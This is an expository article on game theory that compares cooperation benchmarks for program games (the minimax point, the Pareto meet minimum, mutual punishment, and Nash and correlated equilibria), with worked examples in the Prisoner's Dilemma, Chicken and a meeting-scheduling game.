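# Pareto-Optimal Mutual Minimax Payoffs as a Benchmark for Cooperation in Program Games

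## Program games and the payoff benchmarks

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the text of the other players' programs and then picks an action for its owner. This is an idealised model of agents that can inspect one another before they act. Program games are of interest because they allow conditional commitment. A player can write a condition such as "cooperate if the other does" into code that the other side reads, instead of making a promise that could be broken, as in an ordinary game.

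Such commitments can support many outcomes, some good for everyone and some poor. The usual benchmarks for how well a set of programs cooperates are payoff profiles, which list one payoff for each player. A natural standard is that an outcome should be efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player and worse for none, and should give every player at least their minimax payoff, the most they could get if the others were doing their worst to them. "Pareto-optimal mutual minimax" has no settled definition in game theory, and here it means the set of outcomes that meet both conditions. That set usually contains many outcomes, so writers on program games also use single payoff profiles as minimum benchmarks, which are easy to confuse with one another.

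### Base games, programs and equilibrium

Every program game rests on an ordinary game, the base game. Each player in it has a set of actions, and a payoff function uᵢ gives player i a number for every combination of actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard first example:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz imagines two programmers who each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Whatever the other does, keeping the space private (defecting) gives a programmer one unit more. Players who choose their actions directly therefore both defect and get 1 each, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

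*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) turns the base game into a program game by treating a program as a function from the other player's program to an action. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, player 1's action is p₁(p₂), player 2's action is p₂(p₁), and both receive the base game's payoffs for that pair of actions. The definition requires every program to halt against every other, since two programs that each began by running the other would never return an action. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume this, while Tennenholtz ensures it by restricting players to a language without loops, in which programs can still compare two texts and branch on the result.

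A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose strategies are programs, meaning that no player gains by replacing only their own program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definition, with "open-source games" being the other common name for program games.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they match, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players play only once. But a pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program still gets at most 1. Saying that the first pair cooperates well and the second does not therefore requires a standard beyond equilibrium.

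### Efficient payoffs and the minimax point

Such a standard first needs a set of feasible payoffs, the profiles that players can produce together. Authors define this set differently. Tennenholtz lets each player use a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over their own actions, with each player drawing separately. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, also let the players agree to act on the outcome of a public random device. Their feasible set is then the convex hull of the payoff table, meaning every weighted average of its cells. The two definitions give the same set in the Prisoner's Dilemma above but different sets in the Scheduling Game below.

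An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no feasible outcome is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, state the definition relative to any given set of outcomes, which is useful when the feasible set changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cell except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal. The two cells in which one player exploits the other qualify because the exploiter already has 3, the highest payoff in the table, and any change that helps the victim lowers the exploiter's payoff.

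Mutual cooperation is the benchmark here because its total payoff is 4, compared with 3 when one player exploits the other. If exploitation had the higher total, the players could flip a public coin to decide who exploits whom, and both would expect to do better than by cooperating. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* rules this out for repeated play by requiring that twice the reward for cooperation exceed the sum of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs. The payoffs in the table above satisfy that condition.

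Efficiency, then, places no limit on how badly one player may fare. The minimax payoff supplies the limit. For player 1 it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of [ max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ],

where s₁ and s₂ are mixed strategies. It is easiest to read from the inside out. Fix some strategy for player 2 and let player 1 make the best possible reply. Then look through all of player 2's strategies for the one that makes this best reply worth least. The result is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold a player 1 who responds as well as possible. Tennenholtz calls the number a threat point, and Fudenberg and Maskin call the profile of all players' numbers the minimax point. With two players it is also the most that a player can guarantee without any help, by a theorem of John von Neumann's from 1928, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the limit in those terms.

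In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1's best reply is to defect, which gives a payoff of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Player 2 minimizes this by never cooperating, so v₁ = 1. By symmetry v₂ = 1, and the minimax point is (1, 1).

An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. This definition follows Tennenholtz in allowing equality, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin require strictly more than the minimax payoff. The threshold is natural for program games because a player can always submit a program that ignores the others and plays the strategy that guarantees vᵢ, so no program equilibrium gives anyone less. Tennenholtz also proved that every feasible payoff profile at or above the minimax point is the payoff of some program equilibrium.

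In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcomes that meet both demands form a bent line. It runs from (1, 2.5), where player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, through mutual cooperation at (2, 2), to (2.5, 1). Every point on the line, including the two lopsided ends, is a Pareto-optimal mutual minimax outcome as defined above, so the standard does not pick out mutual cooperation alone.

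### The Pareto meet minimum

The closest thing to a named benchmark of this kind in work on program games is the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM. DiGiovanni and colleagues take the set E of all efficient outcomes and record, for each player separately, the lowest payoff that the player gets anywhere in E. The PMM is the profile of those lowest payoffs:

PMM = ( min of u₁ over E, min of u₂ over E ).

They argue that players who can renegotiate a bad outcome will get at least this payoff, under certain assumptions about what the players believe about each other.

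The PMM of a two-player game can be read straight off the payoff table. Player 1's entry is player 1's payoff in the outcome that player 2 likes best, with ties broken in player 1's favour. This outcome is efficient, and any outcome that gives player 1 less is inefficient because it gives player 2 no more. Randomising does not change the answer, since a weighted average of cells never gives player 2 more than the best cell in it.

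In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 does best by defecting while player 1 cooperates, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Player 2 likewise gets 0 in player 1's best outcome, so the PMM is (0, 0). No play of the game produces this outcome, because the two payoffs always add up to at least 2. Even mutual defection gives both players more than 0, so a pair of programs could exceed the PMM without cooperating.

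The problem arises because exploitation counts as an efficient outcome. If we count only efficient outcomes at or above the minimax point, each player's lowest payoff is 1, and these minimums occur at the two ends of the bent line. (Without randomising, (2, 2) would be the only such outcome.) In general, with two players and shared randomness, each player's floor under this restriction is the larger of their minimax and PMM payoffs.

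DiGiovanni and colleagues credit the name to the economist Matthew Rabin. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, showed that when two players talk at length before playing a game, each gets in equilibrium at least as much as in their worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium of that game. The 2025 definition instead takes the minimum over all efficient outcomes, whether or not they are equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. If Rabin's "Pareto-efficient" means that no other equilibrium is better, which seems the natural reading, his bound for this game is (1, 1), while the later PMM is (0, 0).

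### Chicken and mutual punishment

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to give way:

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 dares with probability q, player 1 gets an average of 6 − 4q from swerving and 7 − 7q from daring. Both fall as q rises, so player 2 does the most harm by always daring, and player 1's best reply is to swerve and get 2. The minimax point is (2, 2), although no cell of the table gives both players 2. The PMM is also (2, 2), because player 1 gets 2 in the cell where player 2 gets the highest payoff, 7. The two benchmarks agree because swerving is the best reply to a player who always dares, and the resulting outcome is Pareto-optimal.

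The mutual punishment payoff is what the players get when each plays the strategy that minimaxes the other. In this game that strategy is to dare, so the payoff is (0, 0), well below the minimax point.

It can never exceed the minimax payoff. Write m₁ and m₂ for the two punishing strategies. Player 2 chose m₂ so that no reply at all earns player 1 more than v₁. The strategy m₁ is one of those replies, so

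u₁(m₁, m₂) ≤ max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, m₂) = v₁,

and the same argument with the players exchanged covers player 2. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, put it in terms of a cap: a minimax strategy caps the opponent's payoff, whatever the opponent is trying to do. The two payoffs are equal when punishing also happens to be a best reply to being punished. That is so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection does both jobs and the mutual punishment payoff is again (1, 1). In Chicken it is not, because the best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve, and a player busy punishing does not swerve. Punishing can be costly even when the other side is not hitting back. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which holding one player to a minimax payoff of 0 costs the punisher 2 in every round.

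Mutual punishment is a real possibility in program games. Tennenholtz's construction extends to any base game. Each program plays its part in some target outcome if the other program's text matches its own, and otherwise plays the minimax strategy against the other player. Suppose both players in Chicken write programs of this type, but player 1 aims at (7, 2) and player 2 at (2, 7). Because the texts differ, each program punishes the other player by daring, and both players get 0. Either target would have been an equilibrium if both players had chosen it.

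Sauerberg and Oesterheld raise the same problem. Under theorems of this kind, every efficient, individually rational profile is available, but the players still have to agree on one. If each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 7. No agreement can give both drivers 7, because the two payoffs in this table never add up to more than 12.

The term "mutual minimax" comes from work on punishment in repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin use "mutual minimaxing" for the punishment phase in their two-player repeated games, and *Repeated Games With Intervention* (2011) defines a "mutual minmax profile" as a set of actions that holds every player to their minimax payoff at once. Read literally, a Pareto-optimal mutual minimax would be a punishment profile that is also efficient. Few two-player games have such a profile. Mutual punishment pays each player at most their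 minimax payoff, and every individually rational outcome pays at least that. If the punishment profile were efficient, every individually rational outcome would have to pay exactly the same as it does, and cooperation would add nothing. This is true of zero-sum games but of none of the games in this section, which is the reason to read the phrase instead as a set of efficient outcomes above the minimax point.

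With three or more players, a profile that minimaxes everyone may not exist. Fudenberg and Maskin show this with a game in which three players each have two actions, and all of them get 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minimax point is (0, 0, 0). But of three players, two must lean the same way, each putting at least half their probability on the same action. The third can join them and expect at least 1/4. So the minimax point still exists, as a list of three separate calculations, while no one set of strategies enforces all three entries. Tennenholtz's construction for many players copes with this by storing a separate punishment for each possible deviator. (There is a further wrinkle: punishers who share a random signal that their victim cannot see may be able to hold the victim lower still. Fudenberg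 and Maskin set that possibility aside, in line with the rest of the literature on repeated games.)

### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a third game as their running example. Two people leave it to AI assistants to fix a time for a meeting, and they meet only if the assistants settle on the same slot. Player 1 likes slot 1 best, player 2 likes slot 2 best, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all:

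| | Player 2 in slot 1 | Player 2 in slot 2 | Player 2 in slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 in slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 in slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 in slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are theirs. The benchmark figures for this game, like those for the other two, come from working directly with the tables.

To punish player 1, player 2 has to randomise. If player 2 always chose the same slot, player 1 would choose it too and get at least 1. If player 2 picks the three slots with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, player 1 expects 3q₁ from slot 1, q₂ from slot 2 and q₃ from slot 3, and will choose the slot with the largest payoff. Player 2 minimises that payoff by making all three equal. If 3q₁ = q₂ = q₃ = v, then v/3 + v + v = 1 because the probabilities sum to one, so v = 3/7. Player 2 therefore mixes 1/7, 3/7, 3/7, choosing player 1's favourite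 slot least often, and player 1 can expect no more than 3/7 from any reply. By symmetry, player 1 can hold player 2 to 3/7 by mixing 3/7, 1/7, 3/7, so the minimax point is (3/7, 3/7).

If the punisher could not randomise, the minimax payoff would be 1 instead of 3/7. Fudenberg and Maskin remark that minimax payoffs are often lower with mixed strategies than with pure ones. A deviating program may read in the punisher's text that the odds are 1/7, 3/7, 3/7, but it gains nothing from this as long as it cannot see the draw. The deviator also needs a private draw. If its text shows that it always picks slot 1, a punisher can read this and pick another slot, leaving it with nothing. Mixing 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 with a private draw earns its owner 3/7 on average, whatever slot the punisher picks.

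Mutual punishment in this game also pays (3/7, 3/7). Player 2's punishing mix makes all three slots equally good for player 1, so player 1 earns 3/7 against it with any strategy, including the one that punishes player 2. Adding up the cells gives the same result, since player 1 expects 3 × 3/49 from slot 1, 3/49 from slot 2 and 9/49 from slot 3, for a total of 21/49, or 3/7. The players meet with a probability of only 15/49.

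The payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3) are efficient, but (1, 1) is not, since moving the meeting from slot 3 to slot 1 helps player 1 without hurting player 2. Whether any other payoffs are efficient depends on which of the two conventions about randomness applies. With a public coin, the players can both go to slot 1 on heads and slot 2 on tails, so they always meet and expect 2 each. Every weighted average of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is then feasible and efficient. If the players can only randomize separately and each chooses evenly between slots 1 and 2, they miss each other half the time and their expected payoffs are (1, 1). No other separate mix is efficient either, so without the coin the only efficient payoffs are (3, 1) and (1, 3). DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming continuous action sets, on the ground that program games extend to players who share a random source.

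Each player gets a payoff of 1 in the other's favourite cell, so the PMM is (1, 1) under both conventions. Meeting in slot 3 also gives (1, 1), but is not efficient.

### How the benchmarks line up

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Scheduling Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual punishment payoff | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (3/7, 3/7) |
| Minimax point | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3/7, 3/7) |
| Pareto meet minimum | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
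| Lowest payoffs among efficient outcomes at or above minimax | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

The only relations in the table that hold in every game are that mutual punishment never pays more than minimax and that the last row is never below the two rows above it. The PMM is below the minimax point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal to it in Chicken and above it in the Scheduling Game. The order varies because the PMM depends on how little a player gets when the other has their way completely, while the minimax payoff depends on how much harm the other can do deliberately.

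The same result can look good by one benchmark and poor by another. Suppose two programs earn their owners 1 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have defected on each other and receive their minimax payoffs, the least that any program equilibrium can give them, yet these payoffs are well above the PMM. In the Scheduling Game, the same payoffs are more than twice the minimax payoffs but only equal the PMM, and player 1 could have received 2 more without reducing player 2's payoff.

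## From 1928: minimax as the lower bound, compared with Nash and correlated equilibrium

### The payoff a player can secure alone

The minimax payoff measures how much harm a hostile opponent can do. It is a good lower bound for cooperation only if players can secure it on their own, and John von Neumann proved that they can when there are two players. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* recounts that Émile Borel had posed the problem and also communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928) contains the full proof.

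Suppose player 1 must settle on a mixed strategy, and player 2 may then pick whatever reply hurts player 1 most. The best that player 1 can guarantee is the maximin payoff,

max over s₁ of [ min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ],

which is the minimax formula with the two operations swapped. The guarantee can never exceed the minimax payoff v₁, because it has to hold against player 2's punishing strategy too, and nothing earns player 1 more than v₁ against that. Von Neumann's theorem is that the two numbers are equal.

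The Scheduling Game shows why the theorem needs mixed strategies. With fixed slots, player 1 can guarantee only a payoff of 0, but player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 1. With randomisation, both values become 3/7. Player 1 guarantees this payoff by choosing the slots with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and player 2's punishing mix prevents player 1 from getting more.

A short proof (not von Neumann's own) uses only convexity. Each mixed strategy of player 2 gives a list of player 1's expected payoffs, with one entry for each of player 1's actions. These lists form a convex set, because mixing two strategies mixes their lists in the same proportions. By the definition of v₁, every list has at least one entry that is v₁ or more, so the set never meets the region in which all entries are below v₁. That region is also convex, so some plane separates the two. None of the plane's coefficients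 is negative, because the region extends downwards without limit in every direction, so they can be rescaled to sum to one and used as probabilities. If player 1 chooses actions with these probabilities, player 1 gets at least v₁ whatever player 2 does.

Von Neumann's theorem concerned zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Hargreaves Heap and Seven explain that it carries over to every two-player game because the calculation uses only player 1's payoffs. It assumes that player 2 tries to minimize those payoffs, whether or not player 2 has any reason to. A player may need quite different strategies to secure their own minimax payoff and to hold the other player to theirs. In Chicken, for example, a driver secures a payoff of 2 by swerving and holds the other driver to 2 by daring.

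### Nash and correlated equilibria pay at least minimax

In a Nash equilibrium (s₁*, s₂*), neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Player 1 therefore gets the most that any strategy could earn against s₂*. Since v₁ is the smallest value that this maximum takes as player 2's strategy varies,

u₁(s₁*, s₂*) = max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂*) ≥ v₁.

Correlated equilibrium drops the assumption that the players randomise separately. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, set it out in the form that most authors now use. Chance draws a pair of actions from a distribution p that both players know, and each player privately learns only their own half of the pair, as a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to obey whenever the other obeys. For player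 1 this means that, for every recommended action s₁ and every alternative t₁,

Σ over s₂ of p(s₁, s₂) [ u₁(s₁, s₂) − u₁(t₁, s₂) ] ≥ 0.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, with independent draws. So does a public lottery over several Nash equilibria. Aumann also argued that correlated equilibrium is a more natural concept than Nash equilibrium. If the players start from the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given their own information, then an outside observer will see their actions follow a correlated equilibrium distribution. This argument does not require the players to know one another's strategies, as the usual argument for Nash equilibrium does. The result depends heavily on the common prior, and Aumann discusses how it changes without one.

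With two players, the minimax bound also holds for correlated equilibrium. Player 1 could ignore every recommendation and play the strategy that secures v₁, which gives at least v₁ whatever distribution player 2's actions follow. By the definition of correlated equilibrium, obeying the recommendations gives player 1 at least as much, so player 1's equilibrium payoff is at least v₁.

### Three players and hidden coordination

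With three players, the argument for Nash equilibrium still works, but the one for correlated equilibrium can fail. Suppose player 1 and two guards each pick one of two doors. Player 1 gets 0 if both guards are at the door she picks and 1 otherwise. If the guards choose independently, they do the most harm by each tossing a fair coin. Both are then at any given door with probability 1/4, so player 1 gets 3/4 on average. If they instead share a coin toss that player 1 cannot see, they can always pick the same door, which holds her to 1/2 on average.

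Player 1 can secure only 1/2 alone, by also tossing a coin. Von Neumann's theorem applies if the guards count as a single opponent, which can correlate its moves. The minimax payoff is 3/4 in the sense used here, which excludes hidden correlation among punishers.

Now suppose each guard gets a payoff of 1 for catching player 1 and 0 otherwise. A device picks a door by a fair draw and recommends it to both guards, then recommends a door to player 1 by a separate fair draw. This is a correlated equilibrium, because a guard who disobeys catches nobody and player 1's recommendation reveals nothing about where the guards are. Player 1's expected payoff is only 1/2, compared with at least 3/4 in every Nash equilibrium. In a program game with several players, the right lower bound therefore depends on whether some of the programs can share random numbers that another program cannot read.

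### How repeated games made minimax the benchmark

The folk theorems for repeated games show that the minimax lower bound is about as tight as it could be, which matters because a bound that no equilibrium reached would be of little use as a benchmark. The theorems consider players who play the same base game forever and discount the future, so that a payoff one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. In the oldest version, the players keep to some target outcome, and if anyone departs from it, the others minimax that player forever. A deviator gains once and then gets at most the minimax payoff in every later round. If the players are patient enough, no one deviates, so every feasible payoff profile strictly above the minimax point is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

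The weakness of this construction is that punishing may hurt the punishers, who might then prefer to stop. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point onward, including points the players never expect to reach. James Friedman solved this problem by having players punish with a permanent switch to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. That threat is credible, but it supports only payoffs above those of the chosen equilibrium. Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* that it supports payoffs all the way down to minimax in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a Nash equilibrium gives all players their minimax payoffs.

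Another approach is to punish deviators just long enough to wipe out their gain, then punish anyone who fails to punish them, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that this works without discounting. Fudenberg and Maskin found that it can fail with discounting. In their counterexample, the punisher loses 2 per round while the punished player gets 0, so each successive threat has to be harsher than the last. Longer punishments help only so much because distant rounds count for little. Each step requires a δ closer to 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough for every step.

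Their own solution for two players is to punish both at once. After any deviation, each player minimaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the target outcome. A deviation during the punishment restarts it.

Chicken illustrates this with a one-round punishment. The target is for both drivers to swerve, which pays 6 each. A driver who dares instead gets 7 now, 0 in the punishment round, and 6 in every later round. Averaged with weights (1 − δ), (1 − δ)δ and so on, this is worth 7(1 − δ) + 6δ², which is no better than 6 when δ ≥ 1/6. In the punishment round, both drivers are supposed to dare. A driver who does so gets 0 now and 6 in every later round, which is worth 6δ. A driver who swerves gets 2 now but restarts the punishment, which is worth 2(1 − δ) + 6δ². Daring is at least as good as swerving when δ ≥ 1/3.

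So drivers who give the next round at least a third of the weight of the present one can sustain the efficient outcome. The 2 in the condition 6δ ≥ 2 is the minimax payoff. A driver can always get that much by swerving, so the punishment and the return to cooperation must together be worth at least as much.

With more than two players, the folk theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's matching game, all three players always receive the same payoff, so they cannot punish one player without punishing themselves equally. Their minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are. In every round, some player can get at least 1/4 by deviating. If the lowest equilibrium payoff is α, that player can expect at least (1 − δ)/4 + δα. In equilibrium this cannot exceed α, so α ≥ 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin restore the theorem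 by rewarding the punishers afterwards, for games whose payoffs vary enough to treat the players differently (the set of individually rational payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players).

Mixed punishments are hard to enforce because players see which action a punisher took but not the probabilities behind it. A punisher who prefers one action in the mix can therefore choose it every time. Fudenberg and Maskin keep the punisher indifferent by making later rewards depend on the action taken, but those rewards must be finely tuned to the discount factor. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that are robust to changes in discounting. It finds that under perfect monitoring they support a large set of payoffs, but a smaller one than the standard folk theorem, because the robustness requirement makes mixed actions hard to enforce.

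The theorems also assume that there is no known last round. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long two-player game, a small probability of facing an irrational opponent can restore approximately every individually rational payoff, provided the modeller chooses the right kind of irrationality. This extends the folk theorem to finitely repeated games but does not narrow its predictions. Program games reach a similar range of payoffs in a single play by using conditions written into code instead of future rounds.

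### Payoffs in the three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns more, so a player would disobey any recommendation to cooperate. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, and it pays each player the minimax payoff of 1. Aumann gives a version of the dilemma in which the exploiter gets 6, the victim 0 and mutual cooperators 2 each. Letting a fair coin decide who exploits whom would give each player 3 on average, but the player chosen as victim would refuse to cooperate, since a shared random source can coordinate the players' choices without binding them.

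Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In the two pure ones, one driver dares and the other swerves, with payoffs of (7, 2) and (2, 7). In the mixed one, each driver dares with the probability q that makes the other indifferent between swerving and daring. Setting 6 − 4q = 7 − 7q gives q = 1/3, and each driver's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67.

A mediator can improve on this. In Aumann's example, the mediator draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both players swerve, only player 1 dares, or only player 2 dares. A player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and so obeys. A player told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, and also obeys, because swerving gives an expected payoff of 4 and daring gives 3.5. Each player gets 5 on average, and no lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both players that much.

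The obedience conditions determine the best the mediator can do. Let a be the probability that both drivers are advised to swerve, b that only player 2 is advised to dare, and c that only player 1 is. Player 1 obeys advice to swerve only if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, or a ≤ 2b. Player 2's condition is a ≤ 2c. Together they give a ≤ b + c, so a is at most 1/2. The total payoff is 12a + 9(b + c), which is at most 9 + 3a and hence at most 10.5. Taking a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4 achieves this, with 5.25 for each driver. The mediator cannot achieve the efficient symmetric outcome, 6 each, because a driver who was sure that the other would swerve would dare.

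Correlation can also make both drivers worse off. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to dare with probability 1/5, only the first with probability 2/5, and only the second with probability 2/5. The obedience conditions still hold, but each driver gets 3.6, which is less than the 14/3 of the mixed Nash equilibrium but still more than the minimax payoff of 2.

The Scheduling Game has seven Nash equilibria. Meeting in any one of the slots is an equilibrium, with payoffs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). The other four are mixed, and in all of them the players often miss each other:

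| Slots that both players mix over | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| 1 and 3 | 3/4, 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2, 3/4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3/7, 3/7 |

The last of these is the mutual punishment profile, in which punishing is a best reply. Using a public coin to choose between slots 1 and 2 is a correlated equilibrium, so the players can reach the efficient payoffs (2, 2) without outside enforcement.

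| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Scheduling Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax point | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3/7, 3/7) |
| Pareto meet minimum | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Lowest symmetric Nash payoff | (1, 1) | (14/3, 14/3) | (3/7, 3/7) |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | (1, 1) | (5.25, 5.25) | (2, 2) |
| Efficient symmetric outcome | (2, 2) | (6, 6) | (2, 2) |

A Nash payoff can thus be above or below the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), which is each player's lowest payoff among efficient outcomes. Mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, is above it, while all four mixed equilibria of the Scheduling Game are below it. A Nash equilibrium below the PMM must be inefficient, but one above it can also be inefficient, as mutual defection is.

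### How large the gaps can be

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, measure such gaps with two ratios of welfare, the sum of the players' expected payoffs. The mediation value is the highest welfare in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. It measures how much a mediator who can only give advice adds. The enforcement value is the highest welfare in any outcome divided by the highest in any correlated equilibrium. It measures how much more the mediator could add with the power to dictate actions.

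In Chicken, the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare is the mixed one, at 28/3. The mediation value is 10.5 ÷ (28/3) = 9/8, and the enforcement value is 12 ÷ 10.5 = 8/7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, advice doesn't raise welfare, so the mediation value is 1, while the enforcement value is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Both ratios are 1 in the Scheduling Game.

For two players with two actions each, Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value is never above 4/3 and that no smaller bound would do. A shorter version of the work, which Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz posted in 2012, has a family of games that approach the bound:

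| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | x, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **a₂** | x − 1, x − 1 | 1, x |

In the two best Nash equilibria, one player gets x and the other gets 1, so welfare is x + 1. A mediator who draws each of the three nonempty cells with probability 1/3 raises welfare to 4x/3. The ratio of the mediated welfare to the best Nash welfare is 10/9 when x = 5 and approaches 4/3 as x grows.

The bound does not hold in larger games. If one player has a third action, or if there is a third player, the mediation value can be arbitrarily large. The enforcement value has no upper limit even with two players and two actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the reward for mutual cooperation to R and the exploiter's payoff to R + 1, with the other payoffs unchanged, makes the enforcement value R. So an efficient outcome can be better than the best correlated equilibrium by any factor, and programs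 that can condition on one another's code might close this gap.

These results hold only for games without negative payoffs, and the ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken cuts the mediation value from 1.125 to about 1.04 without changing anyone's incentives. The minimax point and the PMM just move up by 10. The ratios also assume that players find the best equilibrium of each kind. In the Scheduling Game, both ratios equal 1, although players who settle on the fully mixed equilibrium get 3/7 each instead of 2.

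In some large classes of games, a mediator cannot help the players. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, list zero-sum games and a standard model of competition among firms with linear demand and constant marginal costs. They also describe a stronger device, due to Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, in which players decide whether to commit to the mediator's choice before they learn what it is. In one game where each player has three actions, the only correlated equilibrium gives payoffs of (3, 3), but committing in this way gives (4, 4), and neither player gains by staying out while the other commits.

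The minimax bound applies here too, because a player can always opt out and play the strategy that guarantees their minimax payoff. But the mediator cannot bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who opts out and defects gains whenever the mediator would have had them cooperate, and the other player has already committed and cannot react. By contrast, a program that reads the other player's program can make its cooperation depend on what it reads.

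### Replacing Nash as the standard

Other authors have looked for a better prediction or standard than Nash equilibrium. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2014) begins with games in which people cooperate more than Nash equilibrium predicts. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. When researchers asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 37 of 51 chose $90 or more, and only 3 chose $2.

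For each player i, Rong and Halpern define BUᵢ as the highest payoff i can get when the other player makes a best reply to i's strategy. A perfect cooperative equilibrium is a pair of strategies that pays each player at least BUᵢ. In a Nash equilibrium the other player is also making a best reply, so i's payoff is at most BUᵢ. A perfect cooperative equilibrium therefore always pays each player at least as much as any Nash equilibrium.

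In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so BUᵢ = 1, the same as the minimax payoff. The efficient perfect cooperative equilibria are therefore exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes at or above the minimax point. The standard is too high in games where each player would like the other to give way, such as Chicken and the Scheduling Game, so neither of these has a perfect cooperative equilibrium. In Chicken, a driver who dares gets 7 when the opponent best-replies, but no outcome gives both drivers 7. In the Scheduling Game, an outcome would have to give each player 3, but no outcome does.

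To cover such cases, Rong and Halpern look for the strategies that come closest. A max-perfect cooperative equilibrium makes the smaller of the two differences uᵢ − BUᵢ as large as possible, and every game has a Pareto-optimal one. In Chicken it is mutual swerving, where each player gets 1 less than BUᵢ. In the Scheduling Game, players who randomise separately cannot both get more than 1, so the Pareto-optimal solutions are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The definition gives no way to choose between them.

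Rong and Halpern's cooperative equilibrium itself takes punishment into account. It allows an outcome if every deviation either leaves the deviator no better off after the other player's best reply, or harms the other player, who can then punish the deviator. Every two-player game has such an equilibrium, but the definition can be very permissive. For example, when two players must divide a dollar by naming compatible demands, it allows every division that uses up the whole dollar.

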